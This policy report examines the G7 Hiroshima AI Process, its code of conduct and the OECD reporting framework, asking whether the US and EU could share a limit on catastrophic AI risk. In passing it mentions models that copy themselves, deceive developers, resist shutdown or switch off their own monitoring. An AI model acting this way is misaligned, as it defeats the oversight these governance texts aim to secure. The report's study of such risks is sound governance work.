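# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process as common ground between the United States and the European Union on frontier AI risk

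## The Hiroshima AI Process and what a shared limit on risk would need

The G7 Hiroshima AI Process is a voluntary international framework for organisations that develop advanced artificial intelligence. The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) started it at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, and by the end of that year it had guiding principles and a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which mostly wealthy states compare and coordinate policy, has run a reporting framework in which developers describe how they follow the code. In this report, "Hiroshima process" refers to all of these texts and mechanisms, and "Hiroshima code" refers only to the code of conduct. The United States and the European Union both take part, and China does not. Because Washington and Brussels have accepted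 the same texts, the process could be the basis for a more demanding agreement on how much risk of catastrophe from AI is tolerable.

### What the G7 is and what its texts are worth

The G7 is an informal group of wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has no charter or secretariat, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The presidency rotates each year, and the country holding it sets the agenda and hosts the summit. Envoys nicknamed "sherpas" do most of the negotiating beforehand.

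The EU takes part in the G7 nearly as a full member, though it is not counted among the seven. It has participated fully since 1981, and the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent it, but it never holds the G7 presidency. G7/G20 Documents' *About G7* gives the EU only observer status, while the Commission counts it among the parties that make up the group. This disagreement hardly matters for the Hiroshima process, since Commission President Ursula von der Leyen joined the national leaders in their October 2023 statement.

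The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* says that G7 decisions are not legally binding but still carry considerable political weight, because the members are rich and powerful enough that other countries and international organisations look to what they decide. A government that changes its mind can stop acting on a G7 text without being penalised by a court, but it will damage its reputation and lose some of its partners' trust.

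Such a text has only political weight, so it matters who stands behind it. Every member accepts an agreed declaration, whereas the presidency issues a chair's statement on its own authority. *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024* (Warren and Koch, 2025) counts 232 communiqués, which the leaders negotiated and adopted by consensus, and 22 chair's summaries, in which the host may express views that some participants do not share. A chair's text can still have everyone's support. For example, *The Significant Performance of the G7's 2025 Kananaskis Summit* (Kirton, 2025) reports that all members, including the United States, agreed to the text from that summit in Canada. But the form alone does not prove such support, so a sentence about AI risk in a chair's statement is weaker evidence of the American position than the same sentence in a joint statement. The distinction has become more important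 since 2025, when the G7 stopped producing a single closing communiqué and turned to shorter joint statements on particular subjects.

### From May to December 2023

ChatGPT had been public for about six months when the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima. In their communiqué of 20 May (G7, 2023), they pledged to advance international discussions on AI governance and on interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules should work together without being identical. They also announced a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or music. The group's subjects ranged from copyright to disinformation, according to the Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023), and catastrophic risk was not the main concern.

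The range of issues was still wide in September, when the digital ministers took up an OECD report on generative AI. Their G7 (2023) statement of 7 September lists transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety as the main concerns across the members. It also contains a first draft of ten principles for developers. An eleventh, added by October, covers the protection of personal data and intellectual property in a system's inputs.

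The leaders adopted the result on 30 October 2023. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they welcomed the guiding principles and the Hiroshima code, called on developers to commit to the code, and told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The ministers finished the G7 (2023) Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December. It has four elements: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code, and joint projects, for example on countering disinformation. The joint projects were new, and so were two changes to the principles. The ministers extended the existing eleven from developers to everyone who builds, deploys or uses advanced AI, so far as each principle fits their role, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and on sharing information about emerging risks. They also promised to develop tools for monitoring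 whether companies that commit to the code act on it, which led to the reporting framework.

### Why Washington and Brussels could both accept it

The United States and the EU were taking different legal approaches. On the same day as the leaders' statement, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explained that the order required companies developing models that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to notify the federal government when training them and to share the results of all red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The administration based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, an existing statute. It also had voluntary commitments from fifteen leading companies. The EU was finishing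 the AI Act, a binding law.

A voluntary code suited both the United States and the European Union. It resembled the commitments the White House had already obtained from American companies, and the fact sheet on the order describes the new measures as a complement to Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process. The American order and the Hiroshima principles also overlap in much of their substance, including security testing, protection against cyberattack and the labelling of AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presents the principles and the code as an international complement to the legally binding rules the EU was then negotiating.

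The process could fit both the American and European approaches because it let each jurisdiction choose how to apply the principles, so neither side had to change its laws or defend the other's. In September the ministers wrote that jurisdictions could use anything from "legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments, and various other instruments", or a mixture, and the later texts keep similar wording.

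Governments can share a limit on risk while choosing their own legal instruments, though this freedom is often seen as the weakness of the process. Two countries could hold companies to the same numerical limit, one by statute and the other by contract or licence. The harder problem is that the governments also left the level of risk open. Under the December framework, developers should apply the principles in a way "commensurate with the risk" of the system, but the ministers supplied no scale for that risk. The nearest thing to a limit is a passage, quoted by VentureBeat on the day of the announcement, that rules out introducing systems in a way that "poses substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The leaders did not settle how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

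### The vocabulary of tolerable risk

Other industries have settled how much risk to accept, and civil aviation is the most familiar case. Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. *Risk tolerance* is the amount of risk a society or an authority is willing to accept, stated before anyone judges a particular system. A *risk threshold* expresses that tolerance as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would suffer such a failure about once in 330 years.

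*Acceptance criteria* are the stated conditions under which a developer or regulator judges the remaining risk acceptable. They can include a threshold but usually involve more. British nuclear regulation, for example, treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those thresholds, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

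Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, mostly use capability thresholds instead of direct limits on risk. A *capability threshold* is a limit stated as something a model can do, such as giving a novice effective help with a biological weapon. Developers use these thresholds as a proxy for risk because it is easier to test a model's abilities than to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A similar aviation rule might require extra safeguards for any aircraft able to carry more than 300 people, which would account for how bad a crash could be but not for how often aircraft crash. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the circumstances that decide whether it happens, including who might want to misuse the model.

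A government that accepts a capability threshold has not yet said how much risk it accepts, but there is a fair case for using one. Aviation regulators can work from decades of flight records and fairly stable machines. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier models, and a test of abilities at least gives a result before the harm occurs. Ziosi and colleagues point to recent work that tries to close the gap between capability and risk by tying capability thresholds to modelled scenarios and quantitative risk tiers.

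### Five parts of an agreement

An agreement between governments on tolerable risk needs to specify the harm it covers, the level of risk it allows, how to measure that risk, who judges, and what happens when a developer exceeds the limit. If any of these is missing, two governments can sign the same text and still apply different limits.

The harm has to be specific enough that both sides would recognise the same event as an instance of it. In aviation, "a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing" meets that standard. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is one of the clearer attempts in AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records it as harm that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or that costs the economy several hundred billion dollars. The review still gives the company's framework only 10 per cent for stating its risk tolerance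 as scenarios with probabilities, because the definition is used to classify capabilities and has no likelihood attached. The breadth of the Hiroshima process makes a shared limit harder to set. Deaths from a pathogen, losses from a cyberattack and violations of privacy have no obvious common unit, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on a short list of mass-casualty harms than on everything the ministers listed in September 2023.

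A shared limit on risk needs a number, or at least a category that both sides read in the same way, and a unit of exposure. Aviation counts flight-hours and the nuclear industry counts plant-years. The unit for AI is still open, and the choice affects how much total risk a limit allows. Suppose governments allowed each model a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With twenty such models in use and independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about one in 500 per year. A limit for each model therefore does not cap the total risk to the public. Most current limits have no numerical probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the effort to set thresholds for AI to the 2024 Seoul summit, where 27 nations and the EU signed a ministerial statement and 16 developers made commitments. It finds that definitions of these thresholds remain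 largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines, such as human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a baseline that keeps moving can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each release may add a tenth to the risk of the one before, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each one passes. A shared limit therefore needs a fixed baseline or an absolute measure, together with tests that both sides accept. It also needs a safety margin, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do and users may get around its safeguards.

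A shared limit on risk would need someone to set it and someone to decide whether a given model is within it. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas frontier AI developers have largely written their own thresholds. The G7 has no permanent staff to inspect models, so its members would have to rely on national authorities, the OECD or outside assessors. If each government used its own authority, it would also need reasons to trust the others' verdicts.

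When a system exceeds a risk limit, the usual practice in risk management is for the developer to add safeguards and assess it again, then halt deployment or recall the product if the risk is still unacceptable. Developers' own frameworks vary. In some, crossing a threshold means stopping release or development, while in others it triggers stronger safeguards as work continues. An agreement would also have to fix when the limit starts to apply, since developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and a rule that took effect only at public release would miss that period. A G7 text could not impose any of these consequences, so each government would have to enforce them under its own law or rely on developers to comply voluntarily.

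Has the Hiroshima process survived the January 2025 change of administration in Washington? If so, could the United States and the EU use it to adopt a limit with all five of these parts?

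## What the code of conduct and the reporting framework ask of developers

If the G7 wanted to adopt a limit on catastrophic risk through the Hiroshima process, it would have to build on the guiding principles, the code of conduct and the questionnaire for the OECD's reporting framework. Most of the text relevant to tolerable risk is in a few sentences of each document.

### Two texts with the same eleven headings

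The G7 members promised in the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* to write a code of conduct based on the principles. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has nearly the same eleven headings in the same order, with fuller instructions under most of them. Under heading 3, for example, both texts call for a transparency report on every significant new release, but only the code lists what the report should contain. The list of catastrophic risks also appears only in the code.

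The G7 offered both texts as guidance to follow while governments work out more lasting rules. It called them living documents, and its leaders promised to review and update them. Nearly three years later, the OECD's questionnaire still refers to the same eleven actions.

The two texts also differ by one word in a sentence about unacceptable systems. Under the principles, organisations should not develop or deploy AI in a way that would "enable criminal misuse". The code replaces "enable" with "promote". A developer can enable a crime unintentionally by releasing a model that makes it easier, but promoting a crime suggests some encouragement. The G7 gave no reason for the change, so it may be a drafting accident, but the code's wording favours the developer in a case like the biological-weapon example below.

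### Risk assessment and the words for unacceptable risk

Action 1 is the longest of the eleven and the most relevant to catastrophe. Developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, using both their own tests and independent outside ones. They should test in secure environments and at several points, above all before release, and keep records that let someone trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind the system. The G7 then lists seven kinds of risk that need attention in this testing. Five of them could involve mass casualties or comparable damage:

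- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, such as a system that makes it easier for people, including non-state groups, to develop or obtain weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in software;
- risks to health and safety, including a system's ability to control physical equipment and interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
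- a chain reaction from a single event, with considerable harm to as much as a whole city, field of activity or community.

The other two entries cover discrimination and breaches of privacy, and threats to democratic values such as disinformation.

The mention of a city is the only indication of scale in the list, and no entry includes a number of deaths or a probability. Developers commit to consider these risks only "as appropriate", so a company can decide that an entry does not concern its system. The list has no entry for a model that deceives its developers or resists shutdown, though the entry on self-copying comes close.

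Developers later chose much the same areas for their own capability thresholds. In February 2025 the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together experts from AI companies and from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants pointed out that developers often set these thresholds for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Agreeing on which harms to cover is therefore probably the easiest part of setting a shared limit.

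The code comes closest to a prohibition in its introduction, before the eleven actions, where the G7 calls it "not acceptable" to develop or deploy AI in ways that undermine democratic values, do particular harm to individuals or communities, "facilitate terrorism", "promote criminal misuse" or pose "substantial risks". The wording differs in Action 1, under which developers should test and mitigate so that their systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". In Action 4, the G7 asks for good documentation, especially where systems cause "significant risks to safety and society".

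The G7 defined none of these adjectives, so a reader cannot tell whether a "substantial" risk is larger or smaller than an "unreasonable" one. The choice matters because "unreasonable" in its ordinary sense leaves room to weigh a risk against the system's benefits, while a ban on substantial risks would apply however useful the system was.

### Monitoring, reporting and security

Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release and act on what they find. The G7 encourages them to let users and outsiders report problems, for instance through bounties (payments for reporting a flaw), and to keep records of incidents. Action 2 sets no deadline for a response and does not mention withdrawing a model from the market, which most product-safety regimes treat as the last resort.

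Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report that includes the model's safety and security evaluations, its capacities and significant limitations, an assessment of its effects on society, and the results of the red-teaming used to decide whether it was fit to leave development. This applies from the first "significant" release, so a developer that uses a powerful model only inside the company has nothing to publish under Action 3, even though the code as a whole covers every stage of a system's life.

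The fourth action asks developers to share information with one another and with public authorities, including evaluation reports, safety risks, "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" and attempts to get around safeguards. They should share it with the authorities "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. The action does not name an authority or specify an event that triggers a report. The passage on safeguards refers to attempts by "AI actors", a term that the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* uses for the people and organisations with responsibilities for a system. An AI agent that switched off its own monitoring would fit the passage only on a generous reading.

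Under Action 5, developers should write risk-management policies, put them into practice, publish them, keep them up to date, train staff in them and decide who is accountable for what. Frontier safety frameworks that set capability thresholds are policies of this kind, but the code does not require a threshold. A policy that describes committees and review procedures can satisfy Action 5 without stating when a model would be too dangerous to release.

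Action 6 covers security, which matters for catastrophic risk because anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. The G7 asks developers to keep weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access, to manage vulnerabilities, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. That programme should be consistent with the protection companies give "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Because this is a commercial standard, a company that guards its secrets casually could guard a dangerous model casually too, whereas a standard based on harm would become stricter as the model became more dangerous.

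The remaining five actions have less to do with catastrophe. Action 7 calls for watermarks or similar techniques, where technically feasible, so users can identify AI-generated content. Action 8 asks developers to prioritize research on safety and societal risks, and Action 9 asks them to apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and education. Action 10 supports international technical standards, which could one day provide the common tests needed for a shared limit. Action 11 concerns data quality, personal data and copyright.

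### From the pilot to the first questionnaire

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 members asked the OECD to develop a way of monitoring the code. The OECD ran a pilot that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the participants included developers, global technology companies, research institutions and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. The overview says the pilot ran from 9 July to 6 September, but Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* gives the start date as 19 July.

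The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), the pilot questionnaire, followed the code action by action and printed the relevant passage at the start of each section. Its first question on risk asked how an organisation identifies "the risks referenced in Action 1", and a note directed respondents to the list above the question, which included biological weapons and self-replicating models. Further questions asked which metrics the organisation used to evaluate risk quantitatively and what the limits of those evaluations were. The OECD used the answers only to improve the questionnaire.

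The OECD then streamlined the text, partly to avoid duplicating other reporting schemes, and launched version 1 on 7 February 2025. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven groups:

1. risk identification and evaluation;
2. risk management and information security;
3. transparency reporting;
4. governance and incident management;
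5. content authentication;
6. research on safety and societal risks;
7. human and global interests.

Nearly all the questions are open, and the organisation decides how much to write.

The first question, on how the organisation defines and/or classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks", comes closest to addressing risk tolerance. A similar question in the pilot referred to the code's list of risks, but version 1 omits that reference. The next question mentions only "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse". A developer could answer all 39 questions truthfully without mentioning biological weapons. Version 1 also reduces the pilot's two questions on quantitative metrics to half a sentence, and respondents must cover metrics, incident reporting channels and rewards for disclosure in the same box.

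### How a report is submitted and what happens to it

The OECD publishes the rules of the framework along with the reports. An organisation that wants to take part goes through the following steps.

1. It checks that it is eligible. Its home jurisdiction must be a member of the OECD, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body now joined to the OECD), or an adherent to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence.
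2. It answers every question, leaving out confidential and proprietary information.
3. It attests that the information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge at the time of submission.
4. The OECD Secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. The Secretariat may ask for further information that it will not publish.
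5. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", a label named after the initials of the Hiroshima AI Process.
6. The organisation completes the questionnaire again at least every 12 months. The OECD may also ask for additions between reports.

The Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", and listing an organisation does not endorse it or certify that it complies with the Hiroshima code. The OECD also states in a separate disclaimer that taking part does not amount to compliance or equivalence with any other framework, so a report cannot substitute for compliance with European law.

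The only sanction is removal from the list. The OECD may delist an organisation that turns out to be ineligible, lets more than a year pass without a report, or ignores a request for additional material. It may also delist one that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its own report, but it does not explain who would establish this. Its own staff do not check the substance of reports, so a case would probably have to start with a journalist, a researcher or a whistleblower.

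This ground for delisting also means that a developer is judged against its own description. A company that promises to halt at a certain threshold and then carries on risks its listing, while one that reports having no threshold has no such commitment to break. An organisation that cared about the listing would therefore have some reason to promise less, although the rule also gives a specific promise a little more weight than it would have in a press release.

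### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency, after a second pilot in seven countries. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, that the first version's open questions let very different organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare and verify. They recommended a mixture of structured and open questions, and separate guidance for model developers and for deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use.

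The OECD's new questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, follows much of this advice. Respondents first state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them, and each question is marked with the roles it applies to. The 39 questions became 31 numbered ones, most of them with boxes to tick, which makes the form easier to fill in. It is hardly shorter, though, because lettered follow-ups bring the total to more than seventy. New questions cover AI agents (systems that plan and act with some autonomy), including whether the organisation limits what they may do and can interrupt them.

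The OECD revised the framework mainly to attract small and medium-sized enterprises. In its press release, it described the revision as a way of extending the framework "beyond large model developers" to the wider range of companies that build on or use their models. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report by the launch. The list that the OECD (2026) published includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but also the online fashion retailer Zalando, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Most of these organisations are not responsible for setting thresholds for catastrophic risk.

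The questions on severe risk became more exact in Version 2.0. Question 1 now has a box for organisations that define extra safety measures for "specific dangerous capability thresholds", with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy as examples. Question 1A asks how the organisation defines "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'", whereas Version 1 mentioned unreasonable risks only as an example of a risk category. Developers can also give examples of situations in which their own systems could pose "unreasonable or intolerable risk". Question 2.A asks who has the authority to approve deployment, on what evidence, and with which safeguards in place.

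The answers can still be vague. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its policies, decision criteria or governance processes instead. A footnote to question 1A suggests two types of threshold, one based on capability and one on the severity of harm, including its impact, reversibility and scale. It does not mention likelihood, which a full risk threshold needs. Question 15.A covers what the organisation makes public, but it puts "indicative thresholds associated with systemic risks" in the same box as capabilities, behaviours and limitations, so a tick does not show whether the organisation has published any threshold.

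Some of the changes look more political than technical. Version 1 asked about research on "bias and disinformation", while the corresponding question in version 2.0 lists data quality and information integrity. Two questions tied to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals became one about projects with societal or public benefits. In the OECD (2025) announcement of version 1, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann spoke of companies showing their focus on "safety, accountability, and transparency". A year later his deputy used nearly the same phrase, with "security" in place of "safety". The OECD did not explain these choices, and the 2026 press release still refers to safe AI elsewhere. The changes to the form would make it easier to accept for a government that disliked the older vocabulary, and they do not affect the questions on severe risk.

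The new form also draws on both American and European sources. The external frameworks an organisation can tick include the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the EU Code of Practice. The form's definition of red-teaming comes from a 2024 text of the Trade and Technology Council, a forum of the United States and the EU. Shared definitions like this are a modest step, but common tests would need them.

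The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* leaves the rules for handling reports unchanged, with the same attestation, limited check by the Secretariat and grounds for delisting.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer tests a new model a month before its planned release. In a controlled trial, people without training in biology get much further in planning a biological weapon with the model than with a search engine. The developer has made the commitment the G7 asks for and reports to the OECD every year.

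Action 1 covers this finding almost word for word, since the model lowers a barrier to weapons development for non-state groups. The developer should document the result and put "appropriate mitigation" in place. The developer might filter the model's answers, try to remove the dangerous knowledge through further training, limit access to vetted laboratories, or cancel the release. The code does not rank these options or specify how well a safeguard has to work.

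If a developer chooses a filter that stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and ten people a year each make one serious attempt, about one attempt gets through every ten years. If 10,000 people a year try, about a hundred get through annually. The developer would have to estimate the number of attempts, the chance that someone who gets an answer could build and use a weapon, and the number of people it might kill. It would then have to decide whether the resulting risk was unreasonable. The code leaves all of these judgements to the developer.

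The introduction to the code uses stronger language, stating that a release that would "facilitate terrorism" is not acceptable. A developer with a filter in place will reply that its release does not do this. It can add that it does not promote criminal misuse, which is true of almost any company. The argument would be harder to win under the wording of the principles, because the trial showed that the model could enable such misuse and the filter is imperfect. In either case, the G7 named nobody to settle the argument, so the developer in effect judges its own reply.

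The finding also bears on security, because a thief who took the weights would have the model without the filter. Under Action 6 the developer should therefore protect the weights more carefully. But Action 6 is directed at "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access, so it does not apply if the developer itself publishes the weights for anyone to download. The introduction and Action 1 still apply, but again the developer interprets them. After publication, the developer would have little chance of monitoring misuse as Action 2 recommends, because the model would be running on other people's computers.

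Action 4 includes dangerous capabilities in the information developers should share, and a public health or security agency is an obvious recipient. But the phrase "as appropriate" lets the company decide whether to tell a government, when, and which agency. President Biden's executive order of the same day was firmer, requiring developers of such a model to share red-team results with the federal government.

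Action 3 of the code calls for a transparency report, with details of the safety evaluations and red-team results, only when the developer releases the model. No report is due if the developer cancels the release and keeps using the model internally. A full account of the testing could help an attacker, and the code gives no guidance on how much to withhold. The developer may reasonably publish the conclusion without the method, but outsiders then cannot check how serious the finding was.

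Action 5 could make the greatest difference, but only if the developer has already written a strict policy. If its published policy rules out release once a model gives novices this much help, implementing the policy means withholding the model. But the code equally allows a policy that only requires review by a senior committee, which could then approve the release.

In its next yearly report, the developer answers question 1A by describing its threshold and question 2.A by describing who approved the deployment. The framework has no question about what the developer found in this particular model. Bogen and colleagues observe that the framework is meant to give an overview of an organisation's practices, and that model-level detail belongs in other documents. If the developer releases the model just after a report, almost a year may pass before the next one is due.

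A second developer with the same trial results could cancel its release, inform its government and lock down the weights. Both companies could truthfully say they follow the Hiroshima code, and both could keep their listing. An agreement on risk tolerance would have to lead developers with the same evidence to the same decision, at least in a case this serious.

### Which of the five parts the texts supply

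An agreement on tolerable risk needs five parts. The Hiroshima texts supply some of the definition of harm and some of the means of measurement, but very little of the other three.

| Part of an agreement | Hiroshima code | Reporting framework, version 2.0 | Supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Five kinds of catastrophic risk, only one with an indication of scale | Examples of dangerous capabilities: CBRN, cyberattack, autonomy | Partly |
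| Level of risk | "Substantial" and "unreasonable", both undefined | Each organisation describes its own threshold, if it has one | No |
| Measurement | Red-teaming, outside tests and secure settings, with no common test or baseline | A menu of methods, with a free choice of metrics | Methods only |
| Judge | The developer | The developer; the OECD checks eligibility, completeness and links | No |
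| Consequence | "Appropriate" mitigation, and a general statement that some systems are not acceptable | Possible removal from a web page | Barely |

The gap in the second row would be the easiest to narrow without a new text from the leaders. The OECD could reword question 1A to require model developers to state a likelihood as well as a severity, or declare that they have no such figure. Developers would still set their own limits, but governments could see how far apart those limits were and which came with evidence, giving them something specific to negotiate. Small companies would need an exemption, which the role-based form already makes possible.

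The last two rows are harder because they involve authority over companies, which the OECD lacks. Participants in the 2025 workshop on thresholds did not settle what should happen when a developer crosses one, and the OECD listed this as an open question. Participants also disagreed about whether numerical thresholds were realistic. Some answered the common objection that frontier models have too short a record by saying that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

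## Four views of what the process can do

People who follow the Hiroshima process mostly agree that it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, but they disagree about what to do next. Japan's government and the OECD want to build on the existing texts, because governments with very different laws have already accepted them. CeSIA, a Paris nonprofit that works to prevent major AI risks, wants binding rules and someone to verify compliance. The Trump administration wants each country to make its own rules and keep them light. Others, including a former British prime minister and the head of Anthropic, think serious rules have to include China.

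### Building on what the G7 has accepted

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told an online meeting hosted by France on 9 November 2026 that advanced AI brings new security problems, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Because the effects cross borders, she said, countries have to deal with them together. Japan also hopes to host an AI summit soon, according to Jiji Press's report, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). The 2023 code hardly touches on loss of control, so Japan seems willing to extend the agenda, although Takaichi did not propose a limit in the reported remarks.

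The OECD makes a narrower case. Its page *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* presents the framework as a "common, voluntary structure" for organisations from different jurisdictions. In February 2026 the OECD held a discussion in New Delhi with Japan's communications ministry, Infosys and Microsoft on how such voluntary schemes could complement national policy. The organisers hoped that governments would learn faster this way and converge where safety and rights are most at stake.

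On 29 May 2026 the G7 digital ministers commended the revised framework as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to risk assessment and mitigation more coherent. They also planned talks with the OECD and a network of government testing institutes to make risk assessment frameworks easier to compare, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. These talks come closer to a shared limit than any other current work in the process, because they could lead to common ways of measuring risk.

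*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by two legal scholars in Japan, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), makes the fullest argument for the code as common ground. They point out that G7 members take part in every other major initiative on AI governance and produce about 26 per cent of the world's output. Most of the companies that build advanced systems are headquartered in a G7 country. If these countries make their rules compatible, a developer does not have to prove the same thing to several regulators. Habuka and Socol de la Osa also count it as an advantage that every G7 member is a democracy, which is not true of the UN or the AI safety summits.

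The most useful part of the article explains how a voluntary text can acquire legal force. Companies may follow the code because they expect regulators to adopt something like it later. Buyers can write it into contracts, so that a developer that promised a bank red-teaming and skipped it would be in breach. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent could ask whether it did what the code recommends. Legislators can also copy the code's content or refer to it directly. This has already happened in Japan, where the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024 include the Hiroshima principles for advanced systems. The EU had an opportunity to do the same, since the AI Act provides for codes of practice that are to take international approaches into account.

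These routes work better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. A contract protects only the parties to it, and the victims of a pandemic would not have signed one. Liability deters a company only up to the value of its assets, since it cannot lose more than that. A standard of care taken from the code would also be loose, since the code calls only for "appropriate" mitigation.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa concede that the code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They propose a second edition with a shared glossary, standard formats for transparency and incident reports, and common audit procedures. It would also set criteria for which high-risk systems need certification and make it easier for injured people to obtain redress, perhaps by shifting the burden of proof. Of these proposals, certification matters most for tolerable risk, because someone other than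 the developer would judge the risk.

Even so, the proposed second edition would not set a limit on risk. The two authors want the code to sort systems by their potential for harm, perhaps borrowing the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Such a category determines which models face extra duties, but not how much risk a model may carry after meeting them. The typical risks they would add include hallucinations, deepfakes, copyright infringement and job losses, but none of the mass-casualty harms. They summarise the code's aim as reducing risk to a level that "relevant stakeholders deem acceptable", but the code does not specify who those stakeholders are or how they would decide.

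Some of the evidence for convergence is also out of date. The article, which the journal accepted in October 2024, lists President Biden's executive order and a Canadian bill on high-impact AI among the signs that G7 members were moving in the same direction. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order, and the Canadian bill lapsed when the prime minister prorogued Parliament. The Hiroshima code outlasted both, which may mean that it is durable or that it constrained nobody.

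G7 members tend to act on what they promise. *G7 France*, a volume of essays for the 2026 summit in Évian, scores compliance with 22 of the group's digital commitments at 88 per cent for the EU, 76 per cent for the United States and 71 per cent for Japan, which founded the Hiroshima process. But these scores depend on how much each commitment demanded. A government can comply with a pledge to promote a reporting framework without having to stop a company from releasing a model.

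The best reply to Japan and the OECD is that members accepted the Hiroshima texts because the texts required so little of them. Nobody had to agree on what "substantial" risk meant, so universal acceptance is weak evidence that the same governments would accept a numerical threshold. In *G7 France* (2026), Federica Marconi of the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, makes a milder version of this point about AI and quantum technology, arguing that the difficulty lies in turning shared commitments into "robust operational frameworks".

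Supporters can answer that the G7 at least has access to the people whose agreement it would need. According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), Évian was only the second G7 summit at which leaders held a formal session with private companies, after one with internet executives in 2011. *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, an Associated Press article by Leicester and Chan, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the Évian session that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails and that safety should not be left to technology companies. The G7 could be that forum, though Altman did not commit OpenAI to any limit it might adopt.

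### Making limits binding

CeSIA's July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), contrasts the EU's aviation rules with the AI Act. The EU's standard for large aircraft runs to 1,389 pages and sets the same one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures as the American rules. The regulator checks compliance itself, and its pilots take part in the test flights. Manufacturers cannot sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without outside certification, but under the AI Act, according to the newsletter, AI developers "grade their own homework" against thresholds of acceptable risk they set themselves.

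This criticism applies to the EU's AI Act, which is binding, as much as to the Hiroshima code. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risk or face fines, but it lets them choose what level of risk is acceptable. CeSIA wants both legal force and a precise limit on risk.

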